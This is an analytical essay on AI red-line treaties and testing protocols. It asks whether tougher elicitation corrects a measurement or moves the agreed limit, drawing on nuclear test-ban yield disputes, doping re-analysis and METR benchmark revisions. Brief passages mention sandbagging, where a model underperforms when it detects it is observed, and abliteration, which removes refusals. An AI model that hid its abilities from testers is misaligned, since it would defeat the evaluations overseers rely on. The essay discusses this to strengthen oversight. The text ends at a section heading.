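# When revising an AI testing protocol changes the red line it enforces

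## Background: red lines, testing protocols and the ways treaties are changed

An international red line on artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that states agree nobody may cross. It can apply to what an AI system is able to do or to what people use it for. To enforce a limit on ability, someone has to test AI models against it, and the result depends on the model and on how hard the testers try.

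In a hypothetical case, a group of states has a treaty against AI models that can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. An annex sets out the test, a collection of tasks with a pass mark of 50%, and a model that reaches the pass mark has crossed the red line. A developer releases a model that scores 48%. A year later, the treaty's expert committee revises the test so that testers work harder to bring out what a model can do, and the unaltered model scores 64%. The treaty text and the pass mark have not changed, yet the model is now in breach.

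An engineer on the committee would probably say that it corrected a measurement, since the model could do these things all along and the old test missed them. A government whose company now has to withdraw the model might reply that the committee changed what the states had agreed to, since the model was lawful under the limit the government accepted and nobody asked the government before tightening it. Both accounts fit the facts so far. The difference matters because experts can ordinarily fix a faulty measurement by themselves, while a new obligation ordinarily needs the agreement of the states that must obey it.

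### What a red line limits

An essay on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, distinguishes limits on uses from limits on behaviours. A limit on use applies to people. For example, a ban on mass surveillance in public spaces applies to a police force even if its software is capable of it. A limit on behaviour applies to the system itself, and developers have to show before release that the system will stay within it, so testing matters most for this kind of limit.

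"Behaviour" can mean either what a system does or what it is able to do, though. One of the essay's examples is a system that refuses every request for help with biological weapons, however the user phrases it. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 campaign, explain AI behaviours as what the systems "can do". A model that knows how to help build a weapon but reliably declines would satisfy a rule about refusing and break a rule about ability. Most of the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out of a series of meetings between leading AI scientists, are about ability. One rules out systems that can replicate or upgrade themselves without a person's express agreement and help, and another rules out systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own and cause serious financial losses.

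Red lines like these need much more detail before they can be tested. The IDAIS line on weapons forbids AI systems that "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, but it doesn't specify which actors or how much of an increase is substantial. A state laboratory and a chemistry student would get very different amounts of help from the same model. The OECD.AI essay recommends defining one zone that is clearly acceptable and another that is clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area between them until little doubt remains. It says this is likely to work better for self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than for "power-seeking", where a model that requests more computing power may only be carrying out its task.

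In a treaty, much of that work would end up in the testing protocol, a written procedure, usually in an annex, that sets the tasks, the methods, the testers' effort and the pass mark. The treaty would empower a technical body of experts to keep the protocol up to date. The protocol also needs to state the skills and budget of a reference actor, the person or group whose ability to use the model the test is meant to represent. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* summarises a closed meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, where participants proposed "uplift studies" for red lines on manipulation. Researchers would compare what people achieve alone, what they achieve with the AI system and what the system achieves without them, and then judge whether the gain exceeds an acceptable level.

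### Elicitation, and why a score is a lower bound

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability. The simplest form is prompting, which means rewording the instructions, adding worked examples or telling the model to check its answer. Scaffolding is software around the model that lets it run code, use other tools and act over many steps, sometimes with several copies of the model dividing the work. Testers can also use more computing time by letting the model reason for longer or try each task repeatedly. The most intrusive form is fine-tuning, which alters the model itself through extra training on the ability being tested.

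Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Testers need to do this to measure ability, because developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a task scores zero on it whatever it knows. A malicious user might also remove the refusals if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nine states and nine companies accepted this in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), where the developers acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse.

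AI companies already use all these elicitation methods when they test their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review of their safety policies, quotes one framework that lists fine-tuning, multi-agent setups, prompt optimisation and tools, and that ties the testers' resources to those of the attackers the company is worried about. The reviewers gave it 75% on this point because they wanted more detail on the resources it assumed attackers would have and on how much computing power its testers spent on fine-tuning. A company can leave these details vague, but in a treaty the gap would be serious, because the assumed attacker is the reference actor, and without one nobody can tell how much elicitation is enough.

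However much effort testers put in, success and failure do not carry the same weight. If a model completes a task, it can do the task. If it fails, the testers have learned only that they did not get it to succeed with the methods they tried. Write *s*(*e*) for the score a model gets under elicitation method *e*. Testers who try a set of methods *E* and keep the best result report

*S*(*E*) = the maximum of *s*(*e*) over all *e* in *E*.

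A model's reported score is the maximum over the elicitation methods tried, so adding a method can raise the score or leave it unchanged, but cannot lower it. The model's full ability is the maximum over every possible method, which no tester can compute. The reported score is therefore a lower bound, and better elicitation moves it closer to the model's full ability.

This holds only roughly in practice. A score can overstate a model's real ability through luck, or because the test tasks and their answers appeared in the training data. The experts in London discussed "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If the model underperforms for that reason, its score will understate its ability.

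Allowing repeated attempts is enough to produce the jump from 48% to 64%. Suppose the test has 100 tasks. The model always solves 32 of them, solves another 32 half the time, and never solves the remaining 36. With one attempt per task, its expected score is 32 + 16 = 48. Now let it make ten attempts at each task, and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The chance of failing all ten attempts at a task in the second group is about one in a thousand, so the model solves nearly all of that group and scores about 64.

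Which score is right depends on whom the test is meant to represent. A hacker usually knows at once whether an intrusion has worked and can try again unless the failed attempt alerts the target, so 64% looks closer to the truth for a hacker. Someone following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen may need weeks in a laboratory to discover that a single attempt has failed, so 48% may be the better figure for that person. An engineer who calls the higher score a correction is assuming a reference actor, whether or not the treaty specifies one.

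### Three routes for changing a treaty

Amendment with ratification is the default way to change a treaty. A state proposes new text, the parties negotiate and adopt it, and each government then seeks domestic approval, normally from parliament, before declaring itself bound. This is full state consent, in which every state bound by a change has accepted that particular change. The process can take years and can split the membership. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), which supplies rules where a treaty has none of its own, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If an AI testing protocol were amended this way, the model at 64% would be in breach only for the states that had ratified the new protocol, and a developer could choose where to release it accordingly.

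Simplified amendment is faster because the original treaty lets certain parts, usually technical annexes, change without a fresh round of ratification. Sometimes a vote of the parties is enough. In other cases, a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object first, which is how the International Maritime Organization updates many of its technical rules on ship safety. Each state has, in a sense, consented to later changes by joining the treaty, but it accepted the procedure without seeing what those changes would be. Silence is also ambiguous evidence of agreement. A ministry may have studied the new AI protocol and approved of it, or it may have had nobody on staff who could tell how the revision would affect a score.

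The third route is a decision by the technical body alone. No state votes on the change or has a formal chance to object, although governments may have nominated the experts. Sport works partly this way, with the World Anti-Doping Agency issuing the technical documents that laboratories follow when they analyse samples. This route is attractive for AI because models and elicitation methods change within months, and a protocol that needed parliamentary approval would be several years out of date. But a technical body has only the powers that states gave it. States that let experts maintain a test have not necessarily let them move the limit it enforces, and the document adopted in the opening case may have done both.

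### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding treaty limits the capabilities of AI models. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no capability threshold.

The best-known attempt to get such limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which its organisers launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It asks governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. Less than four weeks before the deadline, there is no such agreement, and a political agreement would still be less than a treaty. The experts whom The Future Society gathered in December 2025 thought governments were likely to avoid binding international constraints.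 These experts preferred to build common standards piece by piece, though many also warned that red lines without technical verification could end up purely symbolic.

Governments have since moved some way towards the idea. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland posted on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Neither the United States nor China was among the 20 countries. Three days later, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which organisers of the Global Call helped to write, urged governments to open negotiations on thresholds and on an authority to verify them. It objected that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own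 limits".

There is more agreement on testing than on limits. On 9 November, the signatories of the Paris Declaration committed to a common evaluation framework with methods that "keep pace with advances in frontier model capabilities", which implies that they expect to keep revising the tests. The declaration contains no red lines, so they did not have to decide how a revision would affect one. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group that co-organised the Global Call, said the text lacked teeth. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework on AI risk within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that a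 testing regime was among the starting points he suggested.

The United States has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI), as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) described in *What's In A Name?*. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. The firms made these promises to their own government, and other states have no claim under them. Talks with China have produced even less detail. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not specify them, as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) recounted in *The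 AI arms race has a new front*.

The newest proposals come from Europe. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails: human control, openness about risks and incidents, checks by independent experts, and public confidence that AI serves good ends. None of them is yet a testable limit on capability. On 1 December EU ministers called for a global agreement to control AI development, according to a Politico report relayed by Charter97's *В ЕС предложили заключить глобальное соглашение о безопасности ИИ* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

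## Read the treaty text: does it prohibit a capability or a test result?

None of these proposals has reached the stage of treaty wording, so a drafter could still write an AI red line in several ways. The choice goes a long way towards settling whether a harder test changes what the treaty prohibits or only improves the evidence. In the opening case, a revised test raised a model's score from 48% to 64% against a pass mark of 50%. The treaty's main article might oblige each party to prevent the release of any AI model:

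- that is able to carry out a serious cyberattack (an ability clause);
- that scores 50% or more on the test in Annex B (a score clause); or
- with which the actor described in Annex A could carry out a serious cyberattack (a reference-actor clause).

An ability clause prohibits a capability, and the testing protocol is evidential because its result is evidence of that capability. A score clause prohibits the test result itself, which makes the protocol defining, and there is no breach apart from the test. British drink-driving law has an offence close to each kind. Driving while unfit through drink is one offence, and a breath reading helps to prove it. Driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the breath is another, however well the person drives.

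Under a reference-actor clause, the protocol also serves as evidence, but testers have to show something narrower, namely what a particular kind of person could do with the model. They can overestimate this by trying too hard or underestimate it by not trying hard enough.

| Clause | The model during its first year, at 48% | The model after the revision, at 64% | What the accused state can still argue |
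|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | In breach without anyone knowing it, if the new test is right | In breach, with evidence | The new test overstates what the model can do |
| Score | Compliant | In breach from the day the new annex takes effect | The testers did not follow the annex, or the revision was invalid |
| Reference actor | In breach if the actor could have made repeated attempts | In breach only if the testers' effort matches the actor's | The testers did more than the actor could |

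If criminals used the model against another country's banks during the first year, that country could argue under an ability clause, but not under a score clause, that the release had been unlawful from the start.

In a treaty, the IDAIS red lines on self-replication and cyberattacks would most naturally become clauses that prohibit a capability. The "capability thresholds" in the appeal that Finland's president posted could become prohibitions on either a capability or a test result, since a threshold implies a number that a test would have to measure.

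### The best case for each reading

The engineer who sees the revision as a correction has a strong argument under an ability clause. Governments object to the model because criminals could use it to break into banks, and criminals will not restrict themselves to the methods in Annex B. Every government that signed also knew, or should have known, that a score is a lower bound on ability, so each accepted the risk that later testers would find more of it. The opposite rule would reward weak testing. A developer would gain by giving testers as little help as possible, and a government with a leading AI company would have a reason to resist every improvement to the test. A model that deliberately underperformed would stay lawful as long as the underperformance went undetected.

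The government replies that, before ratifying, a ministry wants to know which models the treaty would ban, and it can only find out by running the test. The answer depends on both the pass mark and the testers' effort. If the new methods add 16 points to every model's score, keeping the pass mark at 50% has the same effect as lowering it to 34% under the old methods, which few governments would regard as a technical matter.

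Governments bargain hard over such numbers. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated a cap on the size of underground nuclear tests. The head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, think the Americans most likely settled on 150 because it interfered least with their own weapons programme. A state that had bargained this hard over a number would not expect a committee to change it indirectly later.

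The government can add that a developer is able to comply with a published test but not with every test someone may later invent. If nothing limits the testers' effort, a committee could also put a model in breach by having them try harder, without changing the pass mark.

The two sides disagree about a fact as well as about fairness. The engineer assumes that the model had a definite level of ability before anyone measured it, while the government assumes that only the score was definite. Measurement scientists have long had to classify quantities by whether they have a definite value before anyone measures them.

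### Quantities that exist apart from the method

Measuring the length of a steel rod is an ordinary case. JCGM's *2.3 measurand*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, uses the example of someone who wants the rod's length at 20 °C but measures it in a room at 23 °C. The rod is slightly longer in the warm room, so the reading needs a correction. A correction makes sense because the rod has a length at 20 °C whether or not anyone cools the room.

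Other quantities are defined by a written procedure, and scientists can compare a result only with other results from the same procedure. CCQM, the international committee on measurement in chemistry and biology, calls these quantities "method-defined measurands" and takes its definition from a 2016 standard for reference materials.

Food regulators routinely work with these quantities. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN body that sets international food standards, calls a method "defining" if it is by definition the only way to establish the accepted value of what it measures. One of its examples is loss on drying. An analyst weighs a sample, heats it in an oven at a set temperature for a set time, then weighs it again and counts the lost weight as moisture. A hotter oven or a longer wait drives off more, including water held inside crystals, so a powder has no single moisture content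 until someone fixes the temperature and time. National Law Review's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025) reports "intense discussions" among government experts over the method for measuring moisture in whey powder.

A defining method also cannot be wrong in the usual way. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Guidelines for Codex Committees and Task Forces* describes bias as the difference between a method's expected result and an accepted reference value. A defining method supplies that reference value, so its expected result cannot differ from it. Someone who wants to replace the method can argue that another would be cheaper or more useful, but not that the old one gave false readings.

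For ordinary quantities, Codex may list several approved methods side by side, and it expects them to agree on whether a food complies. For a method-defined quantity, it normally allows one method per food and requirement, because two different methods would amount to two different limits. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Comprehensive guidance for the process of submission, consideration and endorsement of methods* has a separate procedure for replacing a defining method. Experts set a timetable, and if the full Commission adopts the new method, it replaces the old one on a designated date. Other types of method also need the Commission's political approval, but the timetable is specific to defining methods. It gives producers a date on which the limit they have to meet will change.

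Some philosophers and scientists have held that every quantity is like loss on drying. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means no more than the set of operations people use to measure it, a view now known as operationalism. Taken strictly, it leaves no room for a more accurate method. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) discusses the diameter of a drilled hole. An engineer would normally say that "diameter" is a good enough definition for rough work, but that precise work has to allow for the hole not being perfectly round. Mari observes that this remark is fallacious on a radically operational view. On that view, the diameter is whatever the gauge reads.

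Hardly anyone thinks about drilled holes this way, because different instruments give nearly the same reading. When independent methods agree, the simplest explanation is that they all measure something that was already there.

### Whether an AI capability exists apart from effort

At the extremes, whether an AI model has a capability doesn't depend on the test, just as a rod's length doesn't depend on how it is measured. A model that breaks into a network at the first request can do it by any standard, and a spell-checker can't do it with any amount of help. The difficulty is with models in between, where the answer can depend on the standard used.

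Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing an attack each time it tries. If *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

With ten attempts that comes to about 1%, with 1,000 attempts to 63%, and with 5,000 to more than 99%. For any *p* above zero, the figure approaches certainty as attempts increase. Given unlimited attempts, nearly every model is "able" to do nearly everything, since even a program that typed at random would eventually produce working attack code. Drafters who wrote an ability clause cannot have meant that, so they must have assumed some limit on the number of attempts, which the word "able" does not specify.

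Whether this matters for a particular model depends on how its best score rises with effort. In the worked example behind the opening case, the model's expected score is 48 with one attempt per task, 56 with two, 60 with three and 62 with four. It then levels off at 64 because the model can't solve the other 36 of the 100 tasks. An engineer could reasonably call 64 the model's ability and regard 48 as an underestimate. But if the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt at each of those 36 tasks, it would still score about 64 with ten attempts, but about 87 with 1,000. In that case, 64 is only the score at ten attempts, and a committee that picks ten over 1,000 is choosing where to set the limit.

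Extra training raises a similar problem. If testers may use any method, they could teach the model a capability it lacked, and the result would show very little about the model the developer released. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct steering of the model's internal workings can bring out, from absent ones, which need explicit training. A drafter could use this distinction to allow testers to bring out latent capabilities but not to add new ones.

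The line between revealing a skill and teaching one would be hard to apply, though, because one round of fine-tuning can do both and the score does not show how much of each took place. Testers have no formula for subtracting the effect of fine-tuning, whereas an electrician can calculate a battery's undisturbed voltage when connecting a voltmeter lowers it. The distinction may also miss the danger, because a criminal who can cheaply train the missing skill into a model with public weights can do the same harm as if the model had the skill on release.

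Researchers who define capability formally tend to include the test conditions in the definition. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by how likely a model is to solve them within a computing budget, with one cut-off for reliable success and another for practical impossibility. A treaty would have to assign the unstable group between them to one side or the other. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, gives a single model three capabilities on the same task: its success rates when it works unaided, when it receives correct answers to the earlier steps, and when it receives false ones.

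*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) offers the definition most favourable to the engineer. It treats capability as a stable pattern of performance across test conditions, not the score on any one benchmark, which is close to the idea of converging methods. This helps the engineer only if the pattern is stable, and a score that keeps climbing with effort isn't stable. These are working definitions for research, and none of them proves that a model has no ability of its own. They do suggest that "able to do X", with no conditions attached, is too vague for specialists, and it would probably be too vague for a court.

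### Stating the effort through a reference actor

A clause defining a reference actor supplies the missing conditions. Annex A might describe two people with computer science degrees, six months, $100,000 and whatever tools are public on the day of the test. If they could make ten attempts without alerting the target, the committee's revision would be a correction, because the test can be right or wrong about what those two people could do.

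For this purpose, elicitation puts an upper bound on what an attacker could get out of the model. If the testers are at least as skilled and well funded as the attacker, the attacker should do no better than they do. A team of 100 full-time contractors could safely stand in for a lone terrorist, but the team might be so much stronger that the accused state could argue the test overstates what the terrorist could do.

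No team can represent everyone who will ever download an open model, because some of those people will invent new methods. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can retest it as methods improve and withdraw it if necessary, but it can't withdraw a model once the weights are public. A drafter therefore has to state whether the actor has the tools that existed when the treaty was signed, those that exist on the day of the test, or those that experts expect within a few years. If the tools are fixed at signature, the limit stays the same but protects people less and less. If the tools are those available on the test date, a compliant model can become non-compliant because somebody published a better hacking program, even if the committee never changes the protocol.

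Elicitation can also put an upper bound on what the model itself can do. Real use may bring out behaviour that testers never saw, perhaps because the model was holding back. Testers might respond by fine-tuning the model on the relevant skill, so that any underperformance lowers its reward during training and tends to disappear. The effort they need depends on how well the model could conceal an ability, not on any attacker's budget.

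The IDAIS red line on systems that replicate themselves without human help belongs here. A reference-actor clause would fit it badly. An ability clause would suit it better, provided the drafters themselves specify how much effort testers must make, such as how much training they must give a model before accepting that it has failed.

### A revised measurement under the Threshold Test Ban

The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty led to a long dispute about a revised measurement. It barred the United States and the Soviet Union from underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, which doesn't depend on how it is measured, so the measuring procedures only provided evidence of whether a test had exceeded the limit. Both countries observed the limit from 1976, although the US Senate did not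 consent to ratification until 1990.

American analysts estimated Soviet yields by measuring the strength of the seismic waves that reached stations around the world and converting it into kilotons with a formula based mostly on explosions in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the waves' energy. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so an explosion there sends out a stronger signal and the formula overestimates its yield. US scientists had known of the problem since the mid-1960s. When they applied the Nevada formula to an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965, it gave 300 kilotons.

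Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions as

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25*m* − 4.95,

where *m* is the seismic magnitude. To use it for Kazakhstan, an analyst first subtracts a correction from *m*. The largest Soviet tests under the treaty had a magnitude of about 6.2. With no correction, the formula gives roughly 630 kilotons for such a test. A correction of 0.2 brings this down to about 355, and one of 0.45 to about 173. The size of the correction therefore decided whether the Soviet Union seemed to be violating the treaty on a large scale or testing close to the limit.

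In 1977 a scientific panel advising the US Air Force agreed that a correction was needed but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. According to van der Vink and Paine, the panel wanted to be fairly sure it would not underestimate Soviet explosions. Evernden and Marsh put the chosen value at 0.2, when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. Critics of the treaty distrusted any such figure, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called every correction "at best an educated guess". From 1981 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

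In January 1986 the CIA changed its method for estimating the yields of Soviet nuclear tests, which lowered its estimates by about 20%. Gordon (1986) reported in *C.I.A., Evaluating Soviet Threat, Often Is Not So Grim as Pentagon* that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, had opposed the change, arguing that seismic readings were no sound basis for judging Soviet tests. The new method still put some explosions above 150 kilotons, though seismologists generally thought the excess was within the margin of error.

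The change weakened the accusation but did not end it. In June 1988, the director of the US arms control agency still testified that violations were likely and that the evidence had grown stronger. In its February 1990 report, the administration dropped the word "likely" and said more vaguely that past evidence suggested a number of tests had exceeded the limit.

The CIA did not need Soviet consent for its new method because it was changing how it read the evidence, not the 150-kiloton limit. The change also had good scientific grounds. Seismic waves that travel along the Earth's surface are much less sensitive to the geology under a test site, and the yields they gave matched the others once analysts used a correction of about 0.45 for Kazakhstan. *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR* (Sykes, 1991) reports that only five tests at the main Soviet site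 since 1976 still had estimates above the limit. Those estimates ranged from 157 to 170 kilotons, which Sykes judged consistent with compliance. The improved method also clearly identified a 193-kiloton explosion from 1973, before the limit applied, so it was not simply more lenient.

In a joint experiment in 1988, Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure a US nuclear test with the on-site technique the Americans preferred, which tracks how fast the shock wave crushes a cable in a nearby hole. The technique gave 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit of 150. Soviet seismic equipment gave 140, which the Soviet news agency TASS reported was the planned size. The State Department declared the test within the limit, and the treaty allowed it to weigh one reading against the rest of the evidence. If the treaty had instead prohibited any test that measured above 150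 kilotons by the on-site technique, the United States would have been in breach.

An AI committee would have less evidence to work from. The treaty's original protocol called for each country to disclose the actual yields of two explosions at each distinct test site so that the other could calibrate its formula, although they did not exchange this data until 1988. AI testers have almost nothing to calibrate against except models in which researchers have deliberately hidden a skill.

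Even with a real physical quantity to measure, the 1977 panel made a partly political choice when it accepted a higher risk of false accusations to lower the risk of missing a violation. An AI committee makes the same kind of choice when it adds elicitation "to be safe", and an ability clause does not make that choice purely scientific.

### New tests on old Olympic samples

Anti-doping authorities routinely apply new methods to athletes' stored samples, which they can re-analyse for up to ten years. For the London 2012 Olympics, the International Testing Agency (2022) reported that re-analysis of 2,727 samples had led to 73 violations and the withdrawal of 31 medals. Most of the cases came from a test that did not exist in 2012. It detects long-term metabolites, which are steroid breakdown products that stay in the urine for longer. For Beijing 2008, the IOC (2017) counted 62 sanctions from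 1,053 re-analysed samples. In January 2026, the International Testing Agency (2026) announced further positive results from Rio 2016 samples that laboratories had reported as negative during the Games, bringing the total to ten.

As The Bridge reported, the anti-doping rules for London 2012 still governed the cases that came out of re-analysis years later. Infobae's *IOC sanctions 12 athletes for failing anti-doping test at London 2012* (2021) reproduces a decision against a weightlifter who had finished fourth. The offence was the "presence and/or use of Prohibited Substances or its Metabolites or Markers" in the athlete's body. Because the rule covered metabolites in general, it applied without revision to those that laboratories had not yet known how to detect.

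For most banned substances, any amount is a violation, so a more sensitive method can only add cases. But a few substances have a threshold. Salbutamol, an asthma drug that athletes may inhale in limited doses, normally counts against them only above 1,000 nanograms per millilitre of urine. A more sensitive instrument makes no difference in this case, because laboratories could already detect much smaller amounts. A more accurate one matters only for samples near the threshold, where it could clear an athlete as easily as convict one. To allow for measurement error, laboratories report salbutamol only above 1,200 nanograms per millilitre. This margin protects the accused, unlike the one the American panel set in 1977, which favoured the accuser.

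An ability clause that doesn't specify how hard to test works like a rule against any trace of a substance. Any success counts as a breach, so harder testing can only produce more breaches. A score clause resembles a limit on a substance's concentration, except that its meaning depends on how the test is run. A pass mark of 50% means something different after the testers move from one attempt to ten, whereas a limit of 1,000 nanograms of salbutamol means the same thing after the laboratory buys a new machine, because the concentration in the sample doesn't depend on how hard the chemist looks for it.

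Re-analysis is also a better precedent for some AI revisions than for others. The metabolites were already in the sample in 2012, and the laboratory added nothing. Giving an unaltered model more attempts at the same tasks is fairly similar, but fine-tuning it on attack techniques is much less so, because the testers add to the model's training before they measure what it can do.

### Clauses that mix the two

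A treaty might well combine these forms, for example by prohibiting "a model able to carry out a serious cyberattack, as determined under Annex B". The first half suggests that the protocol is evidential, while the second half suggests that it is defining. The Vienna Convention requires interpreters to read the annexes together with the main article, so provisions that look purely administrative may settle which kind of protocol it is.

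If an intelligence service or a criminal trial could establish a breach by showing that the model had carried out a serious attack, even though nobody had run the test, the prohibition exists apart from Annex B. Letting the accused state answer a positive result with other evidence, as the United States did in 1988, also suggests that the treaty prohibits a capability. So do provisions for several alternative test methods or for checking the test against real incidents. If only the Annex B result counts and nobody may contest it, the protocol defines the prohibition in practice, even if the main article refers to ability.

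States should be most wary of a treaty that prohibits an ability, makes the committee's finding final and does not specify how much effort testers should make. The committee could describe every increase in effort as a way to get better evidence of the same ability, and an accused state could not rely on a fixed score or challenge the evidence.

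## Identify which part of the protocol is being changed

A state has to know what the committee changed before it can object to a revision. A single document headed "improved elicitation" might repair three tasks, raise the computing budget and allow ten attempts instead of one. A legal adviser should compare the old and new protocols and separate the changes, because a good reason for one may not justify another.

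A change corrects an error if the old test didn't follow its own rules, for instance by marking right answers wrong. It adds effort if testers now do more to bring out the model's ability. It moves the limit if an equally able model, tested with equal effort, would now get a different result. The table shows where each kind of revision usually belongs, with many exceptions.

| Component | Typical revision | Effect on scores | What it usually does |
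|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks | Fix or drop a task that nobody could solve | Up, or down if the fault let models pass unfairly | Corrects an error |
| Leaked or saturated tasks | Swap in new tasks | Down if models had memorised the old tasks or the new ones are harder | Corrects an error if the new tasks are equally hard, otherwise moves the limit |
| Prompts, tools and agent software | Use a better program to run the model | Often up, sometimes unchanged or down | Adds effort |
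| Computing budget per attempt | Let the model work for longer | Up on most hacking tests, little change on some others | Adds effort |
| Number of attempts | Count any success in ten tries | Up | Adds effort, or moves the limit if the reference actor could not retry |
| Extra training | Fine-tune the model before testing | Up, by very different amounts | Adds effort, and may add ability |
| Pass mark and statistical confidence | Require more certainty before finding a breach | None, but compliance findings change | Moves the limit |
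| Reference actor | Assume a richer or more skilled attacker | None directly, but testers have to change their effort | Moves the limit |

The comparison works only if both versions record their settings, and researchers often leave them out. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that test AI models. Many recent models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models stated which setting they used. If an annex leaves out the same information, nobody can work out later what changed.

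### Repairing faulty tasks

Some tasks are impossible because their instructions are ambiguous or assume a tool the model doesn't have. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found seven problematic tasks among the 170 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. It reports results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that it expects the model to complete half the time. Removing the seven tasks raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The older GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, about 28%.

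This is about as clear a correction as a committee could make. However, METR looked for faults only in runs the model had failed, and acknowledged that this makes the procedure highly biased. Any fault that let the model pass without the relevant skill would have stayed in the test. An accused state should therefore ask whether the committee checked the passed runs as carefully as the failed ones.

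Repairs also tend to come with other changes. In January, METR (2026) released a new version of its test that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. GPT-5's measured horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while an early version of GPT-4's fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error, and some of the movement was random noise. But if a treaty had banned models with a measured horizon above three hours, GPT-5 would have gone from permitted to banned.

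METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better test. A research group can make that choice by itself, but a treaty committee that did the same under a score clause would change what the states had agreed to limit.

### Replacing leaked or saturated tasks

If some of a test's tasks have leaked into a model's training data, replacing them with equally difficult new ones corrects an error and usually lowers the score. But a leak is hard to detect from scores alone.

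In March, METR (2026) recalculated its results without the roughly 15% of tasks that were publicly available. Most models' horizons moved by only 5 to 10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from a handful of problems about making AI programs run better, which Opus 4.6 seems to be unusually good at. A leak could also produce such a drop, but Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the ones that mattered most. A committee that dropped those tasks as "leaked" might have removed evidence of a real skill. It should have to show that the leak helped the model, because a task being public is very little evidence that it did.

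Saturated tasks are ones that the leading models nearly always solve. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on AI industry practice, developers typically replace these tasks with harder variants once a test stops distinguishing between advancing models. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described even its expanded test as nearly saturated, and METR now warns on its website that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable.

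Researchers who track progress need harder tasks for this reason, but a treaty with a fixed limit may not. If a model solves every task on a valid test, it is over the limit, and the committee doesn't need to know by how much. Harder tasks can even loosen the limit. Suppose a model scores 64% on 100 tasks, and the committee replaces 20 of the tasks it solves with 20 that it can't. Its score drops to 44%, below the 50% threshold, and the model becomes compliant again.

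The committee may have a good reason for the swap, such as evidence that the old tasks were much easier than a real attack. In that case, it is saying the old limit was in the wrong place and should defend the change on those grounds instead of calling it maintenance.

### Prompts, tools and agent software

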